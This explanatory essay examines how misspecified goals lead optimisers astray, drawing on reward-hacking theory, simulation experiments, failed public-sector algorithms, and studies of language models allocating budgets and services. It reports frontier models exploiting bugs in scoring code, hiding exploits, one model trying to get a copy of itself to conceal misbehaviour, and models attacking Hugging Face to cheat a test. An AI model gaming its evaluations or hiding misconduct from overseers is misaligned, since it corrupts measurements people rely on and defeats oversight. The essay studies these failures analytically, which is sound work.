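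The unhackable version becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, while another cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing. Under the specified goal, the first robot scores 0 and the second averages 0.1. Under the owner's preferences, the first scores 1 and the second averages 0.1. Because the specified goal scores cleaning the kitchen the same as doing nothing, even a small chance of cleaning the attic ranks the second robot higher, although the owner prefers the first.

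Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an AI can randomise freely among its actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. The same result holds when only policies that score close to the best are considered. But if the AI has only a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that neither matches the true ranking nor treats all policies as equal.

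A government that chooses from a short list of tax schedules has finitely many options, so it could in principle find a safe proxy. An AI that can set any rate or randomise between schedules is closer to the case where only an exact ranking is safe.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Every reversal also counts as a failure, however unlikely the AI is to find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an AI learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so no harm follows if its reward ranks solving climate change below clean plates. They stress that a hackable goal need not lead to hacking, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their definition clearly too restrictive. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but experiments are needed to measure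 how often harm occurs.

### Nine wrong goals in four simulations

Pan and colleagues, whose pandemic experiment opened the discussion, tested this directly. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and for the video game Riverraid. They trained AIs of different sizes on each faulty function and scored them by the true one. The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

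The results below show what happened as the networks grew. A "sudden shift" means the AI switched to a different kind of behaviour at some network size and the true reward dropped sharply.

| Simulation | Error in the specified goal | Kind of error | Lower true reward? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
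| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near a junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for poor health too small | Weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
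| Insulin | Medical risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Five of the nine goals led to a lower true reward, four of them through a sudden shift. Only one of the four weighting errors did harm, compared with four of the five other errors. This fits the website example, where wrong weights did much less harm than an omission. But nine cases that the researchers built themselves are too few to show how often such errors do harm.

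In one of the traffic simulations, an AI controls a car that has to join a busy highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the specified goal is a high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger ones stop the car on the slip road so that nobody on the highway has to brake.

Suppose an AI is scored on the average speed of 20 cars. If all of them travel at 90 km/h while one merges, the average is 90. If the merging car stops and the other 19 drive at 100, the average speed rises to 95, but the average commute gets longer because the people in the stopped car are stuck. This is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal effect. Higher average speeds usually mean shorter journeys, but not when the AI raises the average by keeping somebody off the road.

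In the website example, performance on the intended goal declines gradually, so careful designers might notice in time. A sudden shift gives them much less warning. A city that tested the traffic system with a small network would have seen cars merging sensibly, and could not have predicted from those results that a larger network would stop them.

Checking in advance that the specified and true rewards rise together would not have been enough to prevent harm either. Pan and colleagues compared the two in a selection of their settings and found a positive correlation in most of them, including some where larger networks did harm.

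Making the AIs more capable in ways other than enlarging their networks could also lower the true score. In a traffic simulation, letting the AI control acceleration more precisely left the specified score roughly unchanged but lowered the true one. In Riverraid, where the goal put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training at first raised both scores and then lowered the true one. The table lists this error as harmless, but that means only that larger networks did no damage.

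Larger networks did well in Riverraid when the specified goal was to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true goal was the game's score. Better players shot less but lived longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints, so improving on the specified goal also raised the score. Even then, some AIs found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

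### Was the pandemic policy bad?

The pandemic simulation models how an infection spreads through a population with features taken from Austin, Texas, such as its share of adults and number of hospitals. The AI receives test results but not the true number of infections, and its specified goal leaves out the political downsides of restrictions.

The smaller network tightened the rules after intensive-care use had risen, when people could see a reason for it. The larger one tightened them much sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But its strictest rules came when few signs of illness were visible, and the political penalty left it with a lower true reward.

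Better information had a similar effect. When Pan and colleagues increased the amount of random testing, the AI's specified score stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly. This is probably because more tests let the AI detect an outbreak earlier, before the public could.

One could object that the larger network was right. It protected the hospitals without heavy restrictions on average, which is presumably what people want from a pandemic policy. The drop in true reward comes from a term the researchers chose themselves. If people objected only because they could not see the outbreak coming, the government should perhaps have explained the forecast and kept the policy.

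This objection seems right about welfare. The experiment does not show that the simulated residents were worse off, and the stranded drivers in the traffic simulation are much better evidence of harm. But the good results depend on compliance, which the experiment guarantees because its restrictions directly change how residents behave. Real people who saw no reason for the rules might break them, and the hospitals could then fill up. An AI that leaves out political cost has no reason to look for a slightly later or gentler policy that people would follow.

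### Frontier models and their scoring rules

The AIs in those simulations were small and found their exploits by trial and error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes deliberate score manipulation as unlikely in its language models because they were not powerful enough, and warns that its results might not hold for models that are.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives them software tasks that a program scores automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users did not want them. This is some evidence from real systems, at least on software tasks, for Bostrom's argument that a machine could understand what its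 makers meant and still pursue the goal they wrote down.

Asking the models not to cheat did little to reduce reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's figures from 2025. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. Adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%, while an instruction to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%.

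By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements unusable for a leading model. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how many hours skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

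The estimate depends on how one counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. METR judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

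Reward hacking also occurs outside tests, sometimes in odd and fairly harmless ways. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a reward model meant to give it a "Nerdy" personality. Rogero recounts that this reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so later versions of ChatGPT mentioned them constantly. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently in an attempt to cheat.

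These results show that capable models can find weaknesses in a scoring rule that its designers missed. We can't infer from them how often an AI would exploit a measure of welfare, because none of these models was choosing a public policy. A welfare formula would probably be harder to check than a software test, because no program can determine whether a town is better off.

The evidence that exploits have become more sophisticated is stronger than the evidence that more capable models cheat more often. In two comparisons Rogero reports, cheating generally increased with capability, but one found an exception for OpenAI's GPT models and the other for Anthropic's Claude models. A third comparison found less reward hacking in more capable models.

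The newest results also vary widely between developers. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* notes that Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and Grok had one of 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

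The low rates suggest that a very capable model need not exploit its scoring rule often, at least where testers can catch it. They are encouraging only if the models have stopped cheating rather than become better at hiding it. METR raised the possibility that future models could hide such behaviour better after OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

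## Has this happened in real public decisions?

Public bodies have long used formulas to share out scarce help, and some of those formulas had the wrong goal. Most of the systems below were simple: a statistical formula, a standard prediction model or a search through possible timetables. None was advanced AI, and none searched for exploits as METR's test models did. They show how a wrong goal gets into a real decision, but not what happens as optimisation gets stronger.

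An algorithm with a good goal may still be unpopular because its data is bad, the rules it enforces are unlawful, or officials introduced it badly. A rough test is to imagine correcting only the formula. If people would then accept the result, the goal was misspecified.

### A health score that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so a score helps decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The score's stated purpose was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its model predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year.

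The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had poorer access to care and less trust in it. Suppose two patients have four chronic illnesses each. One sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't easily get to them and costs $7,200. An accurate prediction of cost ranks the first patient higher, even though both are equally ill.

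Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. It is not an estimate of what a corrected model would achieve.

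A second experiment comes closer to that. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same records, and changed only what each one predicted:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
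| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It also tested an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. As of 2019, the improved score had only been tested and was planned for a future version.

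This is about as clear a specification error as a real case can offer, because changing the goal removed most of the bias without new data or a new training method. The programmes are partly meant to save money, but even someone who cared only about that would do better to predict avoidable costs than to use the old score. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes don't cut costs across the board, but mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital.

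No patients protested, and few could have known that the score existed. Researchers with unusual access to the model's inputs and goal raised the objection. Doctors could use their own judgement when enrolling patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

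### Livers and a five-year limit

The British score for allocating livers measures something much closer to what patients want, but it counts only benefits in the first five years. Since 2018, the transplant service has used it to decide who is offered most livers from brain-dead donors. The score estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with a transplant, and subtracts how long they would live over the same period without one.

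Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 4.2 of the next five years without a liver transplant and 4.8 with one, while a 60-year-old can expect to live 2 without and 4.3 with. The 60-year-old gets the liver because the gain is larger, 2.3 years compared with 0.6. If the transplant would eventually give the younger patient 25 extra years and the older one 10, counting the whole lifetime would reverse the ranking.

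Patients and some specialists objected that the score left younger people waiting too long. The complaint reached the national press in 2023, but the score was not quickly withdrawn. The five-year limit seems too short, but the right limit is not obvious, because forecasts of survival decades ahead are unreliable and the older patient in the example is in more immediate danger of dying. The dispute is also partly about the goal, since someone who thinks urgency should come first may want the 60-year-old to have the liver even if the forecasts are perfect.

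### Boston's school start times

In 2017, Boston's public schools used an algorithm from an MIT team to redesign school start times. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes the plan's goals in her 2019 essay for The Regulatory Review, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. The plan was meant to start high schools later so that teenagers could get more sleep, and to get young children home before dark. It was also meant to save money, support children with special needs and share the good start times fairly between racial groups.

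By these measures, the plan was a large improvement. Under the old timetable, only 39% of White students started in the desirable slot between 8 and 9 a.m., and they were the only group for whom it was the most common slot. Under the new plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started then.

The plan also changed the start time at 84% of schools. According to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), 17 schools would have opened at least two hours earlier. One elementary school would have finished at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10 p.m., and a father there expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care.

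The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December, as the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports. Families learned their schools' new times the following evening, and more than 8,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December the superintendent dropped the plan. In a letter quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017), he wrote that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

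Families with the best times may have opposed the plan to keep them. The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at one angry meeting came from wealthier areas. But the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility to rearrange their days.

The goal seems to have given too little weight, or none, to the disruption caused by change itself. Parents who have arranged their jobs and childcare around a 9:30 start lose something when the school moves to 7:15, even if they would have been just as happy with 7:15 from the beginning. Goodman suggests that a plan with more weight on stability might have won more support, though it would have been less equitable. The district gave up on changing start times without trying a new schedule.

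The timetable also seems to have broken the district's promise to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, since one such school moved from 8:30 to 7:15. If keeping the promise was a requirement, the designers should have ruled out any timetable that broke it.

Poor consultation made things worse. Officials held 17 community meetings and received more than 10,000 survey responses, which showed a strong preference for starting between 8 and 8:30. But Goodman writes that the consultation did not properly explain how the changes would affect students' schedules. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have agreed that the new timetable was better overall if they had understood its aims. He may be right about the aims, but explaining them would not remove the practical objection of a parent who can't collect a child at 1:55.

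Nobody counted supporters and opponents, so it is unclear whether most families rejected the plan. Many high-school students and their parents celebrated it online, and one mother expected things to fall into place within a year. The objection also did not extend to everything the algorithm produced. Boston kept the new bus plan, which eliminated nearly 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but dropped the new start times, giving up as much as $15 million in savings.

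### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of Covid-19. It told England's exams regulator, Ofqual, to award grades based on teachers' assessments while preventing excessive grade inflation.

Teachers graded and ranked their students in each subject. Their grades were generous, and using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide most university places, from 7.7% to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

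Ofqual therefore predicted the spread of grades at each school from its past results in the subject, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. If the formula predicted two A* grades for a class of 25, the top two students in the ranking got them, even if the teacher thought five deserved one. For small groups, the formula gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical model could reliably predict the results of so few students.

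The formula met the requirements it was given. Results at grade A and above rose by only 2.4% on the previous year. In tests on 2019 data, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, though a student can lose a university place by one grade.

In a consultation beforehand, 89% of respondents had agreed with Ofqual's aims. On results day, the formula lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades, according to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’*. Students protested, and UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020) records that the government abandoned the downgrades four days after results day. Students then received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

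In a statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) said its approach to grading lost public confidence even where it was "operating exactly as we had intended it to". Students would not accept a lower grade based on rankings and predictions for an exam they never had the chance to sit. Ofqual concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable.

Ofqual had an obvious interest in concluding that no design could have worked, and some of its choices are open to criticism. Its formula ignored trends in a school's results, so students at an improving school got no credit for the improvement. Robert Halfon, who chaired the parliamentary education committee, noted that Ofqual published the model's details only on results day, five weeks after the committee had asked for them. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also introduced and withdrew similar models, which supports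 Ofqual's conclusion.

The specification was at fault because it left out the chance to earn one's own grade. Different weights or measures would not have fixed this, since no formula based on other people's past results can provide that chance. An exam could have provided it. According to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*, Ofqual had first advised ministers to hold socially distanced exams or delay them, but ministers cancelled them. In the earlier notation, this removed from Π the policies most likely to be in *A*. The government later accepted the grade inflation it had told Ofqual to prevent, so it had probably given stable grades too much weight as well.

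The 89% figure is a warning to anyone who tests a goal by asking people whether they like it. Respondents judged a description of the aims, and they could approve of it without knowing that they or their children would be marked down a grade. In Boston, many parents similarly supported later high-school start times until they saw what would happen at their own school.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

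The algorithm's goal was only one of several faults in the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Small paperwork mistakes could lead to a demand to repay a whole year's benefit, which pushed many families into debt. A risk model helped choose which claims officials would check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

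Here the rough test gives a different answer. A model with a better goal would have sent officials to different families, but the officials would still have demanded all the money back over small mistakes. The harsh repayment rules, the unlawful use of nationality and the failure of officials and courts to listen to parents each did separate harm, and correcting the formula would have left most of these problems in place.

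Parents also needed a way to challenge the decisions. In Boston, families found that the district offered no way to adjust a single school's time. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi studied a Peruvian government system that classifies households to decide who can receive welfare. According to LSE's summary of the study, *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, such systems need to stay open to scrutiny, revision and democratic challenge.

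### Asking the public about AI and welfare benefits

To avoid these failures, a government might ask people in advance which trade-offs they would accept. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well this works for AI that decides welfare claims. Such AI can decide claims sooner, but it may wrongly reject more of them.

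In the first two experiments, participants compared a public servant with an AI that was up to several weeks faster but often made more false rejections. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves. Among the others, claimants had to answer as non-claimants would, and vice versa.

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
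| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Extra false rejections people would accept for a decision one week faster | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much more willing non-claimants were to use the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants' guess about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guess about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not statistically significant) |

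Only the US sample was representative of the general population by age, sex and ethnicity. With one claimant for every four non-claimants, the overall average is about 4.7 points above the claimants' average and only 1.2 points below the non-claimants'. A designer who used that average would mainly follow the views of people whose claims the AI would never decide.

Asking non-claimants to put themselves in a claimant's place would hardly have helped. In the US, their guesses about claimants were too high by slightly more than the whole gap between the groups, so they seem to have assumed that claimants felt much as they did. American claimants made nearly the same mistake in reverse. The difference in insight is clearer in the UK, where participants earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. Claimants there guessed non-claimants' views almost correctly, while non-claimants' guesses were only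 about a quarter of the way from their own group's views to those of claimants. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits in the past did not noticeably improve non-claimants' guesses.

The UK experiment also tested whether telling people they could appeal to a human if the AI rejected them would make them more favourable to the AI. Participants believed they could appeal, but this made no significant difference to their preferences. Even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, they slightly preferred the public servant, with an average of 45.4. The more people disliked a particular AI, the more they expected to lose trust in a government that used it.

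In a third experiment, 800 Americans, split about evenly between claimants and non-claimants, chose between pairs of AI systems that differed in speed and accuracy. The two groups gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This suggests that the groups don't differ simply because claimants worry more about being wrongly rejected. Non-claimants also overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. Dong and colleagues think claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. If so, a designer who asks only about speed and accuracy will leave those things out of the goal, no matter which group answers.

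These results have limits. The gap of about 6 points on a 100-point scale is modest, and the participants were answering an online survey about imaginary systems. The first experiment was also exploratory, as Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) note in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, an earlier version of the paper. In the third experiment, claimants misjudged how much non-claimants cared about accuracy, so their better insight did not extend to every question.

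Still, a designer can easily report claimants' answers separately before averaging anything, because a representative survey of 1,000 Americans already includes about 200 claimants. It is harder to decide how much extra weight those answers should get, because taxpayers also have a stake in how the benefits system works.

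## Do today's language models choose the policies people would choose?

Ofqual could publish the formula behind its grades, and critics could point to the part they objected to. Nobody can do that with a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. A city official can ask one how to divide a housing budget and get an answer, but the model's developers never wrote down how much a night in a shelter is worth compared with a training course.

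### Where a language model's goal comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and it absorbs people's opinions as well as facts. They then train it to give answers that raters prefer. The raters may be people, whose comparisons developers use to train a reward model, or AIs. In Anthropic's method, called constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

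Those principles come from a document that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. These documents cover firm limits, such as not producing extremist content, and tone, such as how to encourage somebody who has failed an exam.

A document like this affects the model only to the extent that the model is trained to follow it, and the ratings used in training may favour something else. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *SpecEval* that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter its users more, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI said it had weighted different kinds of feedback wrongly. So a weighting error can occur even when nobody has written a formula for welfare.

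Ahmed and colleagues tested how closely 16 models from six developers follow such documents. They used the Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and Google's 2022 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. They had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each of 118 statements in these documents and kept 20 per statement. A language model then judged whether each answer complied.

Their main test sets a low bar, checking only whether a developer's model satisfies the developer's own document when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Google's score may be lower partly because its rules were not written for the Gemini models in the test. The researchers also chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often the models comply in everyday use.

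One low score came from the wording of the Model Spec. It tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure somebody if followed badly, and to offer disclaimers and generic tips instead. The judges therefore failed answers that explained how to perform CPR. Anyone with a person whose heart has stopped would presumably want those instructions. If OpenAI trained a model on the judges' scores, the model would learn to withhold CPR instructions.

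This study had no human comparison group. The researchers checked a small sample of the prompts, but models gave all the scores. Even a perfect score would show only that a model follows its developer's document, which the public may not agree with. Some developers have tried a form of deliberation in which the public helps write the document.

### Comparing models with a formula

A model that follows its document could still divide money or work in ways people would reject, because the documents say little about such choices. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as allocators. Each model assigned maths problems and factual questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Each task represented a chance to work. The test used 63 series of 50 tasks, and the allocator received running figures for efficiency and equality.

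Efficiency here means correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient got. The overall score multiplies the two, much like equality times productivity in the AI Economist. Shi and colleagues also scored some simple rules for comparison:

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
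| Rule: choose among the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and the first two rules beat all of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, putting total output ahead of equality. The figures only partly support this. Every model's allocations were less equal than random ones, but none reached 60% of the efficiency of the rule designed for efficiency, and a committed utilitarian would have done much better. Some models seem to have allocated poorly regardless of their values, because they relied more on the recipients' initial ratings than on how well the recipients did.

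Small changes to the instructions altered the allocations. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. Promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to evidence and social norms raised fairness by 0.03, and presenting fairness as a value in itself raised it by 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to threats, gaining 0.23 in fairness and losing 18 points of efficiency.

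The researchers didn't ask people how they would share out the tasks, so a low score shows only distance from their formula. People might well want a hard maths problem to go to whoever can solve it, but paid shifts to be shared evenly. The recipients also gained nothing from extra work. The effect of the instructions matters even without a human comparison group, because people's choices presumably don't depend on whether the allocator is allowed to write a second sentence.

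### Comparing models with current spending

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, used a more realistic task. In April 2026 they asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas. The budget was $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany, and the prompt described each country's main social problems. Each model did this six times per country, giving 48 budgets. The researchers compared them with approximate shares of actual spending, based on data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries:

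| Area | Approximate actual share | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15.3% in Spain, 14.1% in Germany |
| Health | 27.5% | 18.6% |
| Children and family | 9% | 5.9% |
| Employment | 5.5% | 11.2% |
| Housing | 2% | 8.7% in Spain, 8.2% in Germany |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models fund what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, more than what governments have committed to pay. That is plausible, but part of the pension gap arises because the models had to divide the money among more areas. The reference shares for these five areas and disability already add up to about 94%, while the models also had to fund education, justice, the environment and four other areas. Counting only the five areas in the table narrows the gap, but pensions still get about 26% of the money in the models' Spanish budgets, compared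 with 49% in the reference.

The models also differed from one another. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. The paper's significance tests are doubtful. It reports 49.5 for a statistic that cannot exceed 23 with four groups of six runs, probably because the researchers counted sub-categories of spending as separate observations. The difference on pensions is still large, though, and Claude's figure hardly varied between runs.

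This study had no human comparison group either. Actual spending reflects promises made decades ago, and people may want something different now. Spaniards struggling to find a flat might welcome more money for housing. But GPT-4o's budget would spend about $31 billion on pensions, while the reference share implies at least $156 billion. Spanish pensioners probably wouldn't accept that, and probably few younger people would want it for their parents. As in Boston, a plan that looks reasonable when drawn up from scratch may ignore what people lose when it replaces the existing one.

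Showing people a model's budget and asking whether they like it also can't settle the matter, because their approval would partly reflect the model's influence on them. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments in which people talked to a politically slanted model and then moved their own budget choices towards its slant.

### Comparing models with experts and the public

Research on homelessness comes closer to a human comparison. Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, wrote 170 scenarios in which a charity must choose among four policies. Two experts in each of three cities ranked the options in ten local scenarios, and the researchers compared their first choices with GPT-4.1's:

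| City | GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts | The two experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend, Indiana | 50% | 20% |

Picking at random would give 25% agreement. GPT-4.1 did clearly better than chance and about as well as a second expert, though the South Bend experts agreed with each other in two scenarios out of ten. On ten further scenarios not set in a particular city, GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert 60% of the time, the Barcelona expert 40% and the Johannesburg expert 20%. The model may reflect American debates best, but with ten scenarios and one expert per city, these differences could easily be due to chance.

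GPT-4.1 also chose protection from immediate physical danger more often than the experts did, while they more often chose skills training, a say in decisions, or ties to other people. In one South Bend scenario about people living in their vehicles, the model chose a monitored car park and the expert chose grants to create permanent rooms. Someone who sleeps in a car might prefer either, but the human comparison group was six experts, with no sample of the public or of homeless people. GPT-4.1 had also written nearly all the scenarios and options, so people had little chance to propose other policies.

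Le Coz and colleagues then ran both sides' choices for three Barcelona scenarios through a simulation of 80 people. GPT-4.1's policies met the needs of the simulated homeless people slightly better. However, the simulation relied on another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to determine how each policy would change the simulated people's behaviour, so the result depends on whether those predictions were right.

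*Street-Level AI* (2025) used data on real people who needed homelessness services to test how language models rank who should come first. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with official vulnerability scores, and sometimes a negative one. They were also poor predictors of which services people received. The rankings varied between models and even between runs of the same model. A family has good reason to object if its place in the queue can change when the same model is run again.

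When the models compared two cases at a time, however, their judgements broadly matched those of lay people. This is the only comparison with ordinary people among these studies. The low correlation with official scores does not contradict this result, since those scores are also proxies and the public might disagree with them. But most decisions about scarce housing involve ranking a long list, and the models were least consistent at that task.

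### Hidden preferences and a simulated assembly

The studies discussed so far asked models for a policy. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the preferences behind such answers. They showed 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, many pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and made them choose one outcome from each pair. An outcome might be a 10% fall in global poverty or the gift of a kayak.

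They then gave each outcome *x* an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* fits the answers:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the average for *x* is 1 higher than the average for the other option and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A single set of scores fitted the answers of larger models better, and those answers also contradicted each other less often.

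To find out how a model trades off lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the model's scores for saving *N* people from each country. Suppose *a* is 1 for two countries but *b* is 2.3 higher for the first. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, one life in the first country counts as much as ten in the second. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers say the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks directly.

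No people answered the same questions, so the study does not measure how far the models' preferences are from human ones. GPT-4o never proposed a health policy that valued some lives ten times as much as others based on nationality, which most people would surely reject. That ratio comes from a curve fitted to forced choices, which may not carry over to decisions about real policies. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, even the largest models gave their highest-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time.

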